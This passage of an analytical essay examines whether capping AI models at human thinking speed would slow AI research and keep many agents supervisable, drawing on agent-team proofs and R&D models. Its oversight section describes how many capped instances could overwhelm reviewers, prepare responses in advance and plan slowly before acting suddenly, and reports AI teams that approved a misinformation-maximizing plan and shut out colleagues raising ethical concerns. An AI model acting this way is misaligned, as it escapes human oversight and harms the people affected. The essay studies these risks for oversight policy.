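Several differences besides team size probably helped the second run use fewer tokens than the first. The second run used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the first used a research model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. Anthropic also gave the second team 47 lemmas that the first run had proved, a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and a one-sentence sketch of the route. The team therefore didn't have to plan the whole project or repeat all of the earlier work.

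Under a speed cap, 1,000 agents would have taken about 93 hours to write the second run's tokens, instead of the actual 28.7. Anthropic would have needed about 3,200 agents to match the original time. For the first run, about 1,050 capped agents could have written the tokens in the original 11 days. A company with plenty of chips could have made up for the cap in both runs by using more agents, provided no chain was too long and the larger teams didn't need many more tokens.

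The second team had one lead agent and 999 helpers, which could have created a bottleneck. At 6 tokens per second, a leader needs 4.6 hours to write a 100-token instruction to each helper, compared with 28 minutes at 60 tokens per second. But the agents shared a database where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work, so helpers didn't have to wait for an individual instruction each time.

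Formalization suits large teams because the main steps of the proof are already known. In Lean, one agent can use a theorem's statement in a larger argument while another agent is still proving it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the first run, shows agents working this way. On the first day they proved that certain primes exist, but they didn't finish the later part of the argument that uses those primes until the end of the run.

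Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, to avoid building on false statements. They caught several early.

Even with a published proof to follow, the agents could not reliably estimate how much work a step required. On the fourth day, one of them found that a lemma estimated at a few days' work depended on a theorem estimated at months. The next morning, the shared plan listed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening. A regulator trying to estimate a project's serial depth in advance would have even less information.

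A communication limit that covered shared files would have seriously hindered the first run. Anthropic reports that in early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that showed which statements depended on which and what remained to be proved. The failed attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines.

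The second team managed without Prove2Me, but it had the database and a shared code repository. A ban on direct messages would have left both available, as it would have for Carlini's compiler team. Under a ban on all sharing, each agent would have had to do the whole project alone, and even the more efficient run took 2 billion tokens. At 6 tokens per second, one agent would need more than ten years to write that many.

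Such cooperation doesn't require a large data center either. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of primes. The agents collaborated entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. An inspector looking for clusters with a high computing rate would have no reason to notice this run.

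### Hundreds of results from single agents

New mathematical results do not always require the thousands of agents used in the Navier–Stokes run. Four weeks after that run, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all did. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service available to ordinary customers.

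OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Of the 372 results, 63 percent fully solve the problem and another 27 percent solve special cases. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000, which rules out teams of 10,000 instances.

Of the three limits, only the speed cap would have noticeably delayed these results. A communication limit would have had almost no effect, since a single agent has no other agents to communicate with, and a compute cap at Aguirre's level would have had none. At 6 tokens per second, an agent needs 46 hours to write a million tokens and 39 days to write 20 million. A single chain probably didn't produce all 20 million, because writing that many in three hours would take about 1,850 tokens per second. If that estimate is right, some of the thinking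 probably ran in parallel, and capped instances could do that part in parallel too.

The cap would also have delayed the whole collection by no more than it delayed the slowest result, because the problems were separate and 4,000 capped agents could have worked on all of them at once. A mathematician waiting for a particular proof would notice the difference between three hours and several days or weeks, but the number of proofs produced in a year would hardly change if OpenAI had enough chips.

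Another result came from a longer effort by a few instances. An unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Anthropic reports that this took two sessions and 31 million output tokens. If every token depended on the one before, writing them at human speed would take 60 days. Some of the work could perhaps run in parallel, which would let a capped system finish sooner.

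Binder estimates that AI systems used an average of 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP to solve nine other problems, about 24,000 times less than the Navier–Stokes run. These smaller runs make it less certain that the Navier–Stokes proof needed such a large team. But the Navier–Stokes problem may have been much harder, and OpenAI was trying to solve it quickly after hearing a rumor that somebody else had succeeded. OpenAI may also have used more agents than necessary simply because it had them.

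At least one major October result, a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. It was the strongest progress on the Riemann hypothesis until a full proof in November. Leech and colleagues infer that the October proof took far more than three hours' worth of computation. A speed cap would have delayed it only if the extra computation went to one long line of thought rather than to many agents, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which it was.

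## How much slow copies would speed up AI research

An improvement in AI can speed up the search for the next improvement, and many proposed caps aim to slow this feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. The paper notes that extra researchers bring diminishing returns, because they may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide the most valuable research among themselves. How much a speed cap would slow the feedback depends heavily on the size of these losses.

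### Speed, numbers and a fixed supply of chips

Suppose N researchers each work at speed s. In a simple model, the rate of progress is proportional to

s · N^λ

where λ is the parallelization exponent. Doubling everyone's speed doubles progress. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, which is about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. If λ is 1, nothing is lost by working in parallel, and if it is 0, extra researchers add nothing.

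A company with a fixed amount of computation can respond to a speed cap by running more copies. If it slows every instance k-fold, it frees enough computation for k times as many, and progress becomes proportional to

(s/k) · (k·N)^λ = s · N^λ / k^(1−λ)

The cap therefore slows progress by a factor of k^(1−λ). The table shows the result when k is 50, as it would be if a regulator limited the copies in AI 2027's forecast to human speed.

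| λ | Progress slows by a factor of | Increase in copies needed to restore the original pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 | 310 million-fold |
| 0.4 | 10 | 18,000-fold |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 680-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 270-fold |
| 1 | 1 (no loss) | 50-fold |

Slowing the copies frees enough computation for only a 50-fold increase. To make up the rest, a company would need more than five times as many chips at λ = 0.7 and about 350 times as many at λ = 0.4. For models that now run at about ten times human speed, the loss is smaller, a factor of 2 at λ = 0.7 and 4 at λ = 0.4.

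Slow instances may also cost less per token, because operators can serve more of them in each batch. If the freed computation supported 150 times as many copies instead of 50, the loss would shrink from 3.2-fold to 1.5-fold at λ = 0.7, and from 10-fold to 6.7-fold at λ = 0.4. At λ = 1, the company would make faster progress with slow copies, so it would have chosen them even without a cap.

### Where estimates of λ come from

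Economists call the loss from parallel research "stepping on toes" and estimate it by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of technology across countries, industries or periods. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, which implies a severe loss. Estimates tended to be higher, implying a smaller loss, when research effort was measured by labor, the measure closest to a count of copies. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias.

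These estimates are hard to interpret because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, losses from parallel work are difficult to separate from the diminishing returns that set in as technology advances. If a field doubles its staff and progress barely changes, the new researchers may be duplicating work, or the remaining problems may be harder. The paper also suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might first divide up the tasks that are easiest to parallelize. λ would then fall as the population grew, and an estimate from a few thousand people would be too optimistic for millions of copies.

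In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use λ = 0.6 for AI research and say they know of no good evidence for its value. Their published range of 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3, is for λ multiplied by α, the importance of cognitive labor relative to computation for experiments. They set α at 0.5. If it stayed there throughout, the range would put λ between 0.3 and 1.2. A value above 1 would mean that research teams become more productive per person as they grow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) rules this out by assuming that λ is at most 1.

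Copies could have a different λ from people. Davidson has argued that part of the apparent loss in human research comes from rising salaries and from hiring less able people as a field expands. Neither factor applies to copies, and this would raise their λ. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, which would lower it.

### The effect on a feedback loop

AI research needs computation for experiments as well as for thought, but the simple model leaves out the experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that when the computation for experiments stays fixed, progress is proportional to (s·N^λ)^α. With α = 0.5, each loss factor in the table becomes its square root, so a 50-fold slowdown of each copy reduces progress by a factor of about 3.2 at λ = 0.4 and 1.8 at λ = 0.7.

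Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. By their formula, the extra numbers make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, which multiply to about 15. If a cap held the systems to human speed and the company ran 900 per researcher instead, software progress would initially be 7.7 times as fast as with human researchers alone, about half the speed-up without the cap.

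The difference could grow as the AI improves itself. Davidson and Houlden treat better software as equivalent to more copies. In their model, each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by

2^(β − λα)

where β measures how much harder improvements become to find. With their median values (β = 0.25 and λα = 0.3), each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. If the company instead used every gain to make its researchers think faster, the exponent would be β − α, and each doubling would take 16 percent less time. After ten doublings, software would be improving 5.7 times as fast as at the start, compared with 1.4 times if the gains had gone into copies. A speed cap would rule out the faster route.

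This calculation ignores physical limits on chip speed and the authors' assumption that returns fall as software approaches its limits. They consider all their parameters highly uncertain and give only about 60 percent odds that progress would accelerate at all after the initial speed-up.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth eventually stops accelerating and settles into a steady exponential if generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes, can't fall below some minimum. A speed cap would raise that minimum if thinking took up much of each round, which would lower the final growth rate. The cap would have little effect if most of each round were spent training the next model.

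### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland start by imagining fewer, slower researchers to estimate what more numerous, faster ones would add. They compare three companies that have the same total computation but differ in how many researchers they have, how good those researchers are and how long they can work.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
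|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp stands for a real company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person, for one year. Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp to achieve so little in its week that NormalCorp could match it in at most about a tenth of a year. They argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring at least a similar gain, so full automation would speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20-fold. Someone who expects a much smaller gain should be able to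 explain why adding speed and staff would help far less than losing them would hurt.

They allow for losses from parallel work by making AutomatedCorp's staff 50 times as large as NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only five times smaller than NormalCorp's. This is roughly like assuming λ is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000.

On these numbers, most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. With λ = 0.3, its 50-fold workforce helps only about as much as a 3.2-fold increase in speed. If α is 0.5, the extra speed and staff together make progress about 13 times as fast, not counting the staff's higher quality. If a cap replaced the 200,000 fast researchers with 10 million at human speed, and λ stayed at 0.3, the gain would fall from 13-fold to about threefold.

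Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubted that the step down from a normal company to SlowCorp is so similar to the step up to AutomatedCorp. One argued that SlowCorp would struggle mainly because AI companies have adapted their methods to today's ratio of staff to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per employee and no established way to use them, and it couldn't complete an ordinary large training run in a week. If the whole industry had developed under those conditions, it would have found more automated methods and done better. Much of SlowCorp's handicap would then come from the sudden change, so it wouldn't imply an equal advantage for AutomatedCorp.

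Another objection was that research may be limited by the number of experiments that can be run at nearly the scale of the largest models. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and experiments on very small models may not show whether an idea such as tool use works at all. More researchers can't run more large experiments on the same chips. A reply suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, giving up about four years' worth of algorithmic progress in exchange for many more experiments near that model's scale.

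One commenter considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one because large projects are hard to manage, and 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that even with λ as low as 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp's staff are also 50 times faster. This reply is much weaker under a speed cap, because the company would have the extra copies but not the 50-fold speed, and duplicated insights would become a more serious problem.

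Speed could also matter less than the authors assume. A commenter suggested that thinking longer about how to design an experiment brings steeply diminishing returns. If that is right, AutomatedCorp would gain less from its 50 years of thinking time, so it would lose less under a cap on thinking speed.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

In the model with λ, adding enough copies can make up for any loss of speed. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two research teams that write the same paper produce only one useful result, unlike two identical factories, which can make twice as many robots as one. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

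He proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing and combining their work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. At any moment, this technology limits how many researchers a project can use productively, and raising the limit also takes research.

Whether automated research leads to ever-faster growth then depends on how quickly this limit rises:

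- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the standard prediction of an intelligence explosion survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

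Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each run. The second is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

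The more time is spent waiting for training runs, the less a speed cap would slow AI research, as with laboratory experiments. The cap would slow research more if coordination is the main bottleneck, because the company couldn't make full use of the extra copies.

Suppose that a company runs a million researchers at 50 times human speed and that its technology can usefully coordinate at most 10 million. Under a cap at human speed, the company could run 50 million copies, but 40 million of them would add nothing. In the simple model with λ = 0.7, progress would slow by a factor of 10, compared with 3.2 without the coordination ceiling. If the company were already at its ceiling before the cap, progress would slow by the full factor of 50. The research needed to raise the ceiling would also slow, so the company might stay there longer.

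However, the ceiling for AI could be very high. Trammell expects that automation might bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together, since copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. If that jump were large enough for all 50 million copies to work together, the cap would slow research no more than in the simple model.

### Early measurements

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well AI research can run in parallel. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the effect of a problem getting harder over time. It would also show how many agents can work on a problem before they start duplicating work, and whether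 better coordination tools raise that number.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. One of their four tasks was to improve a program that trains a small language model in five minutes. Four separate agents, each with a quarter of the budget, did no better on average than one agent with the full budget. By the same comparison, four agents running at a quarter of the speed could match one fast agent by the same deadline, which is what a company under a speed cap would want. On the other three tasks, which involved optimizing programs, the four agents did better than one.

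The comparison probably makes the copies look better than they should, because the single agent used its long run badly. As its history grew, it made smaller changes and reasoned less. On a programming-contest task, the researchers took a single agent that had stopped improving and let it make 30 more proposals. It improved its score by 1.6 percent when it kept its history, and by 4.5 percent when it started afresh with only its best program. If developers learn to manage long runs better, speed will become more valuable.

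*AIRA_2* (2026) compares different numbers of agents on machine-learning competitions, scoring them against human entrants. Eight agents working for three hours reached an average percentile of 59.9, compared with 56.8 for one agent working for 24 hours. Both used 24 GPU-hours, so splitting the work among eight agents did not measurably lower the score. But going from four agents to eight added little. After 24 hours, four agents scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8.

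Sharing results made a large difference. When the eight agents couldn't see one another's solutions, they improved quickly but leveled off at about the score a single agent eventually reached. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, 20 separate agents likewise achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain that about 100 achieved. A company limited to isolated copies would probably have a much lower λ.

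Larger teams of agents have worked mainly on engineering. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for a team of 128 and 55 percent for a team of 1,024. The last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points, although the remaining tests may also have been harder.

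Computation for experiments can limit research even when there are plenty of agents. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a project in which more than a thousand agent sessions tried to speed up programs for GPUs, the chips used for AI. Early on, agents were waiting for every GPU, yet the chips were only about 13 percent busy because each agent kept one reserved while doing other work. After a restart that fixed this and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same hardware. The project didn't vary the number of agents, so its results don't show exactly how many it could have used before extra ones stopped helping. A speed cap would slow the work very little while agents were waiting in such a queue.

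These experiments were all far smaller than an effort by millions of researchers working for months. They give some reason to expect that a company would lose little by dividing research among a few capped copies, but much more when adding a thousandth copy.

### Better researchers

The speed and number of copies could both matter less than their ability. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that the best AI researchers might soon make discoveries that no number of human-level researchers could make in the same time. For example, a person who had understood the entire internet might easily reach many ideas that nobody else could. Past data on adding human researchers would then be little help in predicting what such a system could do.

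Davidson agrees that much of the progress, and probably most of it, would come from smarter AI rather than more or faster copies. The model is meant to account for this by converting ability into an equivalent number of copies. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies, mainly because the company can use the gain to train a more capable model.

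In his reply, Davidson illustrates the method with a researcher who is one standard deviation more productive than average. If that improvement is worth three times as many researchers and makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the model assumes each further improvement of the same size has the same effect. He accepts that no number of average researchers could match a genius. The model also assumes extra copies keep helping without limit, which is unrealistic for literal copies. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel.

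The size of the effect is uncertain. Davidson calculated that, under his median assumptions, training with ten times as much effective computation makes research four times as fast. A separate calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, gave only 2.2 times, and he concluded that he may have given ability too much weight.

Trammell also expects AI systems to develop better research judgment much faster than people can, and developers may eventually make them more varied than a human team. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. More varied copies would duplicate less of one another's work, so a capped company could use more of them productively.

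A speed cap doesn't directly limit ability or the computation behind each token. A company could use some of the freed computation to run a larger, more capable model at the permitted speed, instead of running 50 times as many copies. If ability matters as much as Davidson expects, this could recover more of the lost progress than extra copies would, and k^(1−λ) would overstate the slowdown caused by the cap. But the company would first have to develop the better model, with its AI researchers capped at human speed.

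## Whether people could keep up with many slow instances

A speed cap could be worth having even if it hardly slowed research, provided it kept AI at a pace people can supervise. There are two separate aims here. No AI should be able to plan, act and respond faster than people can respond to it, and people should be able to follow what the AI is doing. In *Slowed ASI*, Leong hopes to achieve both with a slow substrate, but he would also reduce the number of agents. If the number of agents is unlimited, a speed cap helps people respond in time much more than it helps them follow what the agents are doing.

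### Time to react

Suppose two AI agents negotiating a contract each make 20 offers and write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each offer. At 750 tokens per second, they finish in less than two minutes. At 6 tokens per second, they take 3.7 hours, and one person could read all the reasoning as it appeared, because only one side writes at a time. Anyone who disliked how the talks were going would have more than five minutes to object before the next offer.

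Extra copies can't speed up this exchange if each offer depends on an unpredictable reply. The same is true whenever an AI has to respond to something it didn't foresee. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says a superintelligence might be able to think and act faster than people or companies can react. A cap largely removes that advantage from any single line of action. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes millions of instances working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A cap would remove the extra speed but wouldn't reduce the number of instances.

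Many slow instances can all act at once. At 6 tokens per second, writing a 300-token email takes 50 seconds, so a million instances could send a million different emails in under a minute. No instance would have worked faster than a person, but nobody could deal with all the emails as they arrived.

A large group can also plan slowly and then act suddenly. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with merely human-level skills could overpower humanity through numbers and coordination. He compares this to a revolution, in which people may quickly start fighting once they see a chance to succeed together. A cap might lengthen the planning stage, but this would help only if people recognized what the AIs were planning.

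### Replies prepared in advance

Copies can also do much of their thinking before they need to respond. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI systems playing chess. While one player chose a move, a faster model guessed the most likely moves, and the waiting player began working on a reply to each guess in parallel. If the actual move matched a guess, the waiting player kept that reply and discarded the rest.

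Ten independent guesses, each with a 20 percent chance of being right, would include the right move 89 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues tried the method in several settings, including web search and online shopping. They predicted the next action correctly up to 55 percent of the time and cut the total time by up to 20 percent. In theory, their basic method can save at most half the time, because it overlaps only two steps.

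Newer systems also prepare for several possible results. While an action is still running, the system in *AOSpec* (2026) drafts possible outcomes and starts working from each one. It keeps only the work based on a draft that exactly matches the real outcome.

The limit of one half applies to the length of the whole task, but the delay before a particular reply can shrink much more, especially when the other side is slow. Suppose a committee takes an hour to reach a decision, and a good response takes 20,000 tokens of thought. A capped instance needs 56 minutes for that, so ten instances could each prepare a response to a different possible decision before the committee announced its choice. Recognizing which response applied might then take only a few seconds.

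With more instances, the AI could plan further ahead. If the committee had ten plausible options at each of six stages, there would be a million possible sequences, and a million instances could prepare for all of them in 5.6 hours. The AI could then respond within seconds six times in a row without breaking the cap.

This works only if somebody can list the plausible options. If the committee does something unexpected, the AI has to think again, and people get their 56 minutes back because of the cap. A cap therefore protects people better in unfamiliar situations than in routine ones.

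Ye and colleagues let their system act in advance only when it can undo the action, and *Speculate with Memory* (2026) also excludes irreversible actions. But an AI can plan an irreversible action without taking it, so these limits don't prevent it from having a plan ready.

### Too much to read

A cap set at reading speed lets one person follow one instance in full. Every additional instance needs another reader, or about four if it runs around the clock and the readers work 40-hour weeks.

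OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. One person reading without a break would need

130,000,000,000 / 6 ≈ 21.7 billion seconds ≈ 690 years

The agents also sent 2.7 million messages. At 10 seconds each, reading them would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

Slowing the agents would give people longer to read the same amount of text, as long as OpenAI didn't add more agents. The table shows how many people would have to be reading at any moment to keep up, assuming the same number of tokens and messages in each case.

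| | 10,000 agents at the original speed | 10,000 agents at human speed | 68,000 agents at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 88 hours | 25 days | 88 hours |
| Readers needed for all output | 68,000 | 10,000 | 68,000 |
| Readers needed for messages only | 85 | 13 | 85 |

A large company could afford to have people read the messages. However, a person can read only about 60 tokens in 10 seconds, and the average agent wrote 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. The readers would see some of what the agents told one another but little of the reasoning behind it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all the reasoning. Even a person with access to every log has to piece it together.

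People also find it hard to stay attentive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They cite research in which experienced programmers relied on shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to show what it would do. They also warn that people who supervise automated systems gradually lose the skills they need to step in. A speed cap gives supervisors more time to think about each decision but doesn't keep those skills in practice.

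The benefit of the extra time also depends on the number of instances. Suppose an instance needs approval after every 3,600 tokens of work, and a person takes a minute to decide. At 60 tokens per second, each instance keeps one reviewer fully occupied. At 6 tokens per second, one reviewer can handle ten instances, but an operator who runs ten times as many instances needs as many reviewers as before.

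*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that human review of AI output becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the work exceeded it, the operator would have to slow the system down, pause some agents or hire more reviewers. Unlike a speed cap, this ties total activity to the number of reviewers available.

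### Samples and AI reviewers

People don't always have to follow the work to judge the result. Lean confirmed the Navier–Stokes proof, so nobody had to read 130 billion tokens to trust it. A business strategy has no comparable test. Even a correct proof doesn't show what else the agents did during the run.

People could also read only a sample of the messages. Reading 1 percent of them would take 75 hours. If 500 messages showed signs of a problem, a random 1 percent sample would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one message did, the chance would be 1 percent. Sampling can therefore detect common habits, but it would probably miss a single decisive message.

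AI reviewers could read everything, even under a speed cap. But a person can read only about 173,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the reviewers would have to condense the Navier–Stokes run about 750,000-fold for someone to read it in one day. People would then depend on the reviewers' judgment of what was important. Reid and colleagues caution that AI judges may make the same errors as the systems they evaluate.

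Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that reviewers within a team could fail badly. They gave AI agents 12 tasks, such as increasing a bank's profits or choosing news articles that would attract the most views, in which business goals conflicted with ethical rules. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than single agents but followed the rules less well. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams for ethics on a seven-point scale, or 2.3 points higher excluding cases where an agent refused the task.

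In the software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One agent approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, even though it had developed a more balanced method. In the consulting teams, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them.

The ethics gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings with the newer Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. The reviewers belonged to the teams whose work they reviewed, so independent reviewers might do better.

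Even if AI reviewers do most of the reading, people still decide what the reviewers should look for, which warnings to act on and when to stop the system. The cap is most useful for deciding when to stop the system. If a person takes an hour to respond to a warning, a capped instance can write only 21,600 tokens before they respond, compared with 2.7 million at 750 tokens per second. But a million capped instances could together write 21.6 billion tokens in that hour.

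### Firms and states as a model

People already oversee organizations that no individual can follow in full. The largest companies employ more than a million people, and governments oversee whole countries. A million human-speed instances would be about the size of such a company, although if they ran around the clock, they could work as many hours as 4.2 million people with 40-hour weeks.

Such a group is still "human-bounded" in the sense that no member thinks faster than a person. But like a large company, it can do things that no individual can do or fully understand.

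Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, sees human organizations as an encouraging precedent. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he notes that spacecraft reach the Moon even though nobody understands every part of the mission. Some people propose plans, others choose among them, and separate teams carry out tasks with fixed budgets while others watch for problems. Drexler would organize AI the same way, with people choosing among plans and AI systems competing and criticizing one another. He argues that this would make collusion difficult and that the whole system could be trustworthy even if some parts were not.

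Evans and colleagues also recommend institutions with checks and balances. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. They think a government's AI systems should audit those used by companies and by other branches of government, and that people should remain part of the process. For example, a labor department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination.

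Arbital's article argues that companies are a poor model for superintelligence. It says companies greatly outperform individuals only on work that is easy to divide. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, but a company the size of Microsoft would probably not have played Go much better in 2010 than its best player alone. If teams of capped copies had the same weakness, people would find it easier to keep up with their strategy than with their volume of work.

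However, Arbital also explains why the restraints people place on companies might not work on copies. Employees have interests of their own and may refuse to take part in something terrible. Executives can be punished personally. Rivals, governments and trading partners are also made up of people, who think as fast as the company's employees. A cap would keep copies at human speed too, but it would not give them independent consciences or a fear of prison. Copies might also coordinate much better than employees, though identical copies don't necessarily have the same goals.

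In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how better coordination could change a company, a scenario he gives only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. A human chief executive can't directly supervise 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could review every piece of work. The company would have much less trouble with employees pursuing their own aims. Its shareholders, however, would know no more about it than they do now, so they would find it harder to tell whether the AI was serving their interests. This difficulty comes from the number of copies and how well they share information, so it could arise even if each copy thought slowly.

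The network scientist Petter Holme distrusts comparisons between AI and human society altogether. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a reply to Evans and colleagues, he points out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent. He adds that developers may soon optimize AI in ways that make it much less like people. If they do, regulators could learn little from the behavior of companies about how teams of copies will behave.

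Where the comparison does hold, regulators still often investigate companies months or years after the events. A large team of capped agents could finish a major project before such an investigation began. Even the 25-day version of the Navier–Stokes run would fit well within the three months between a company's quarterly reports.
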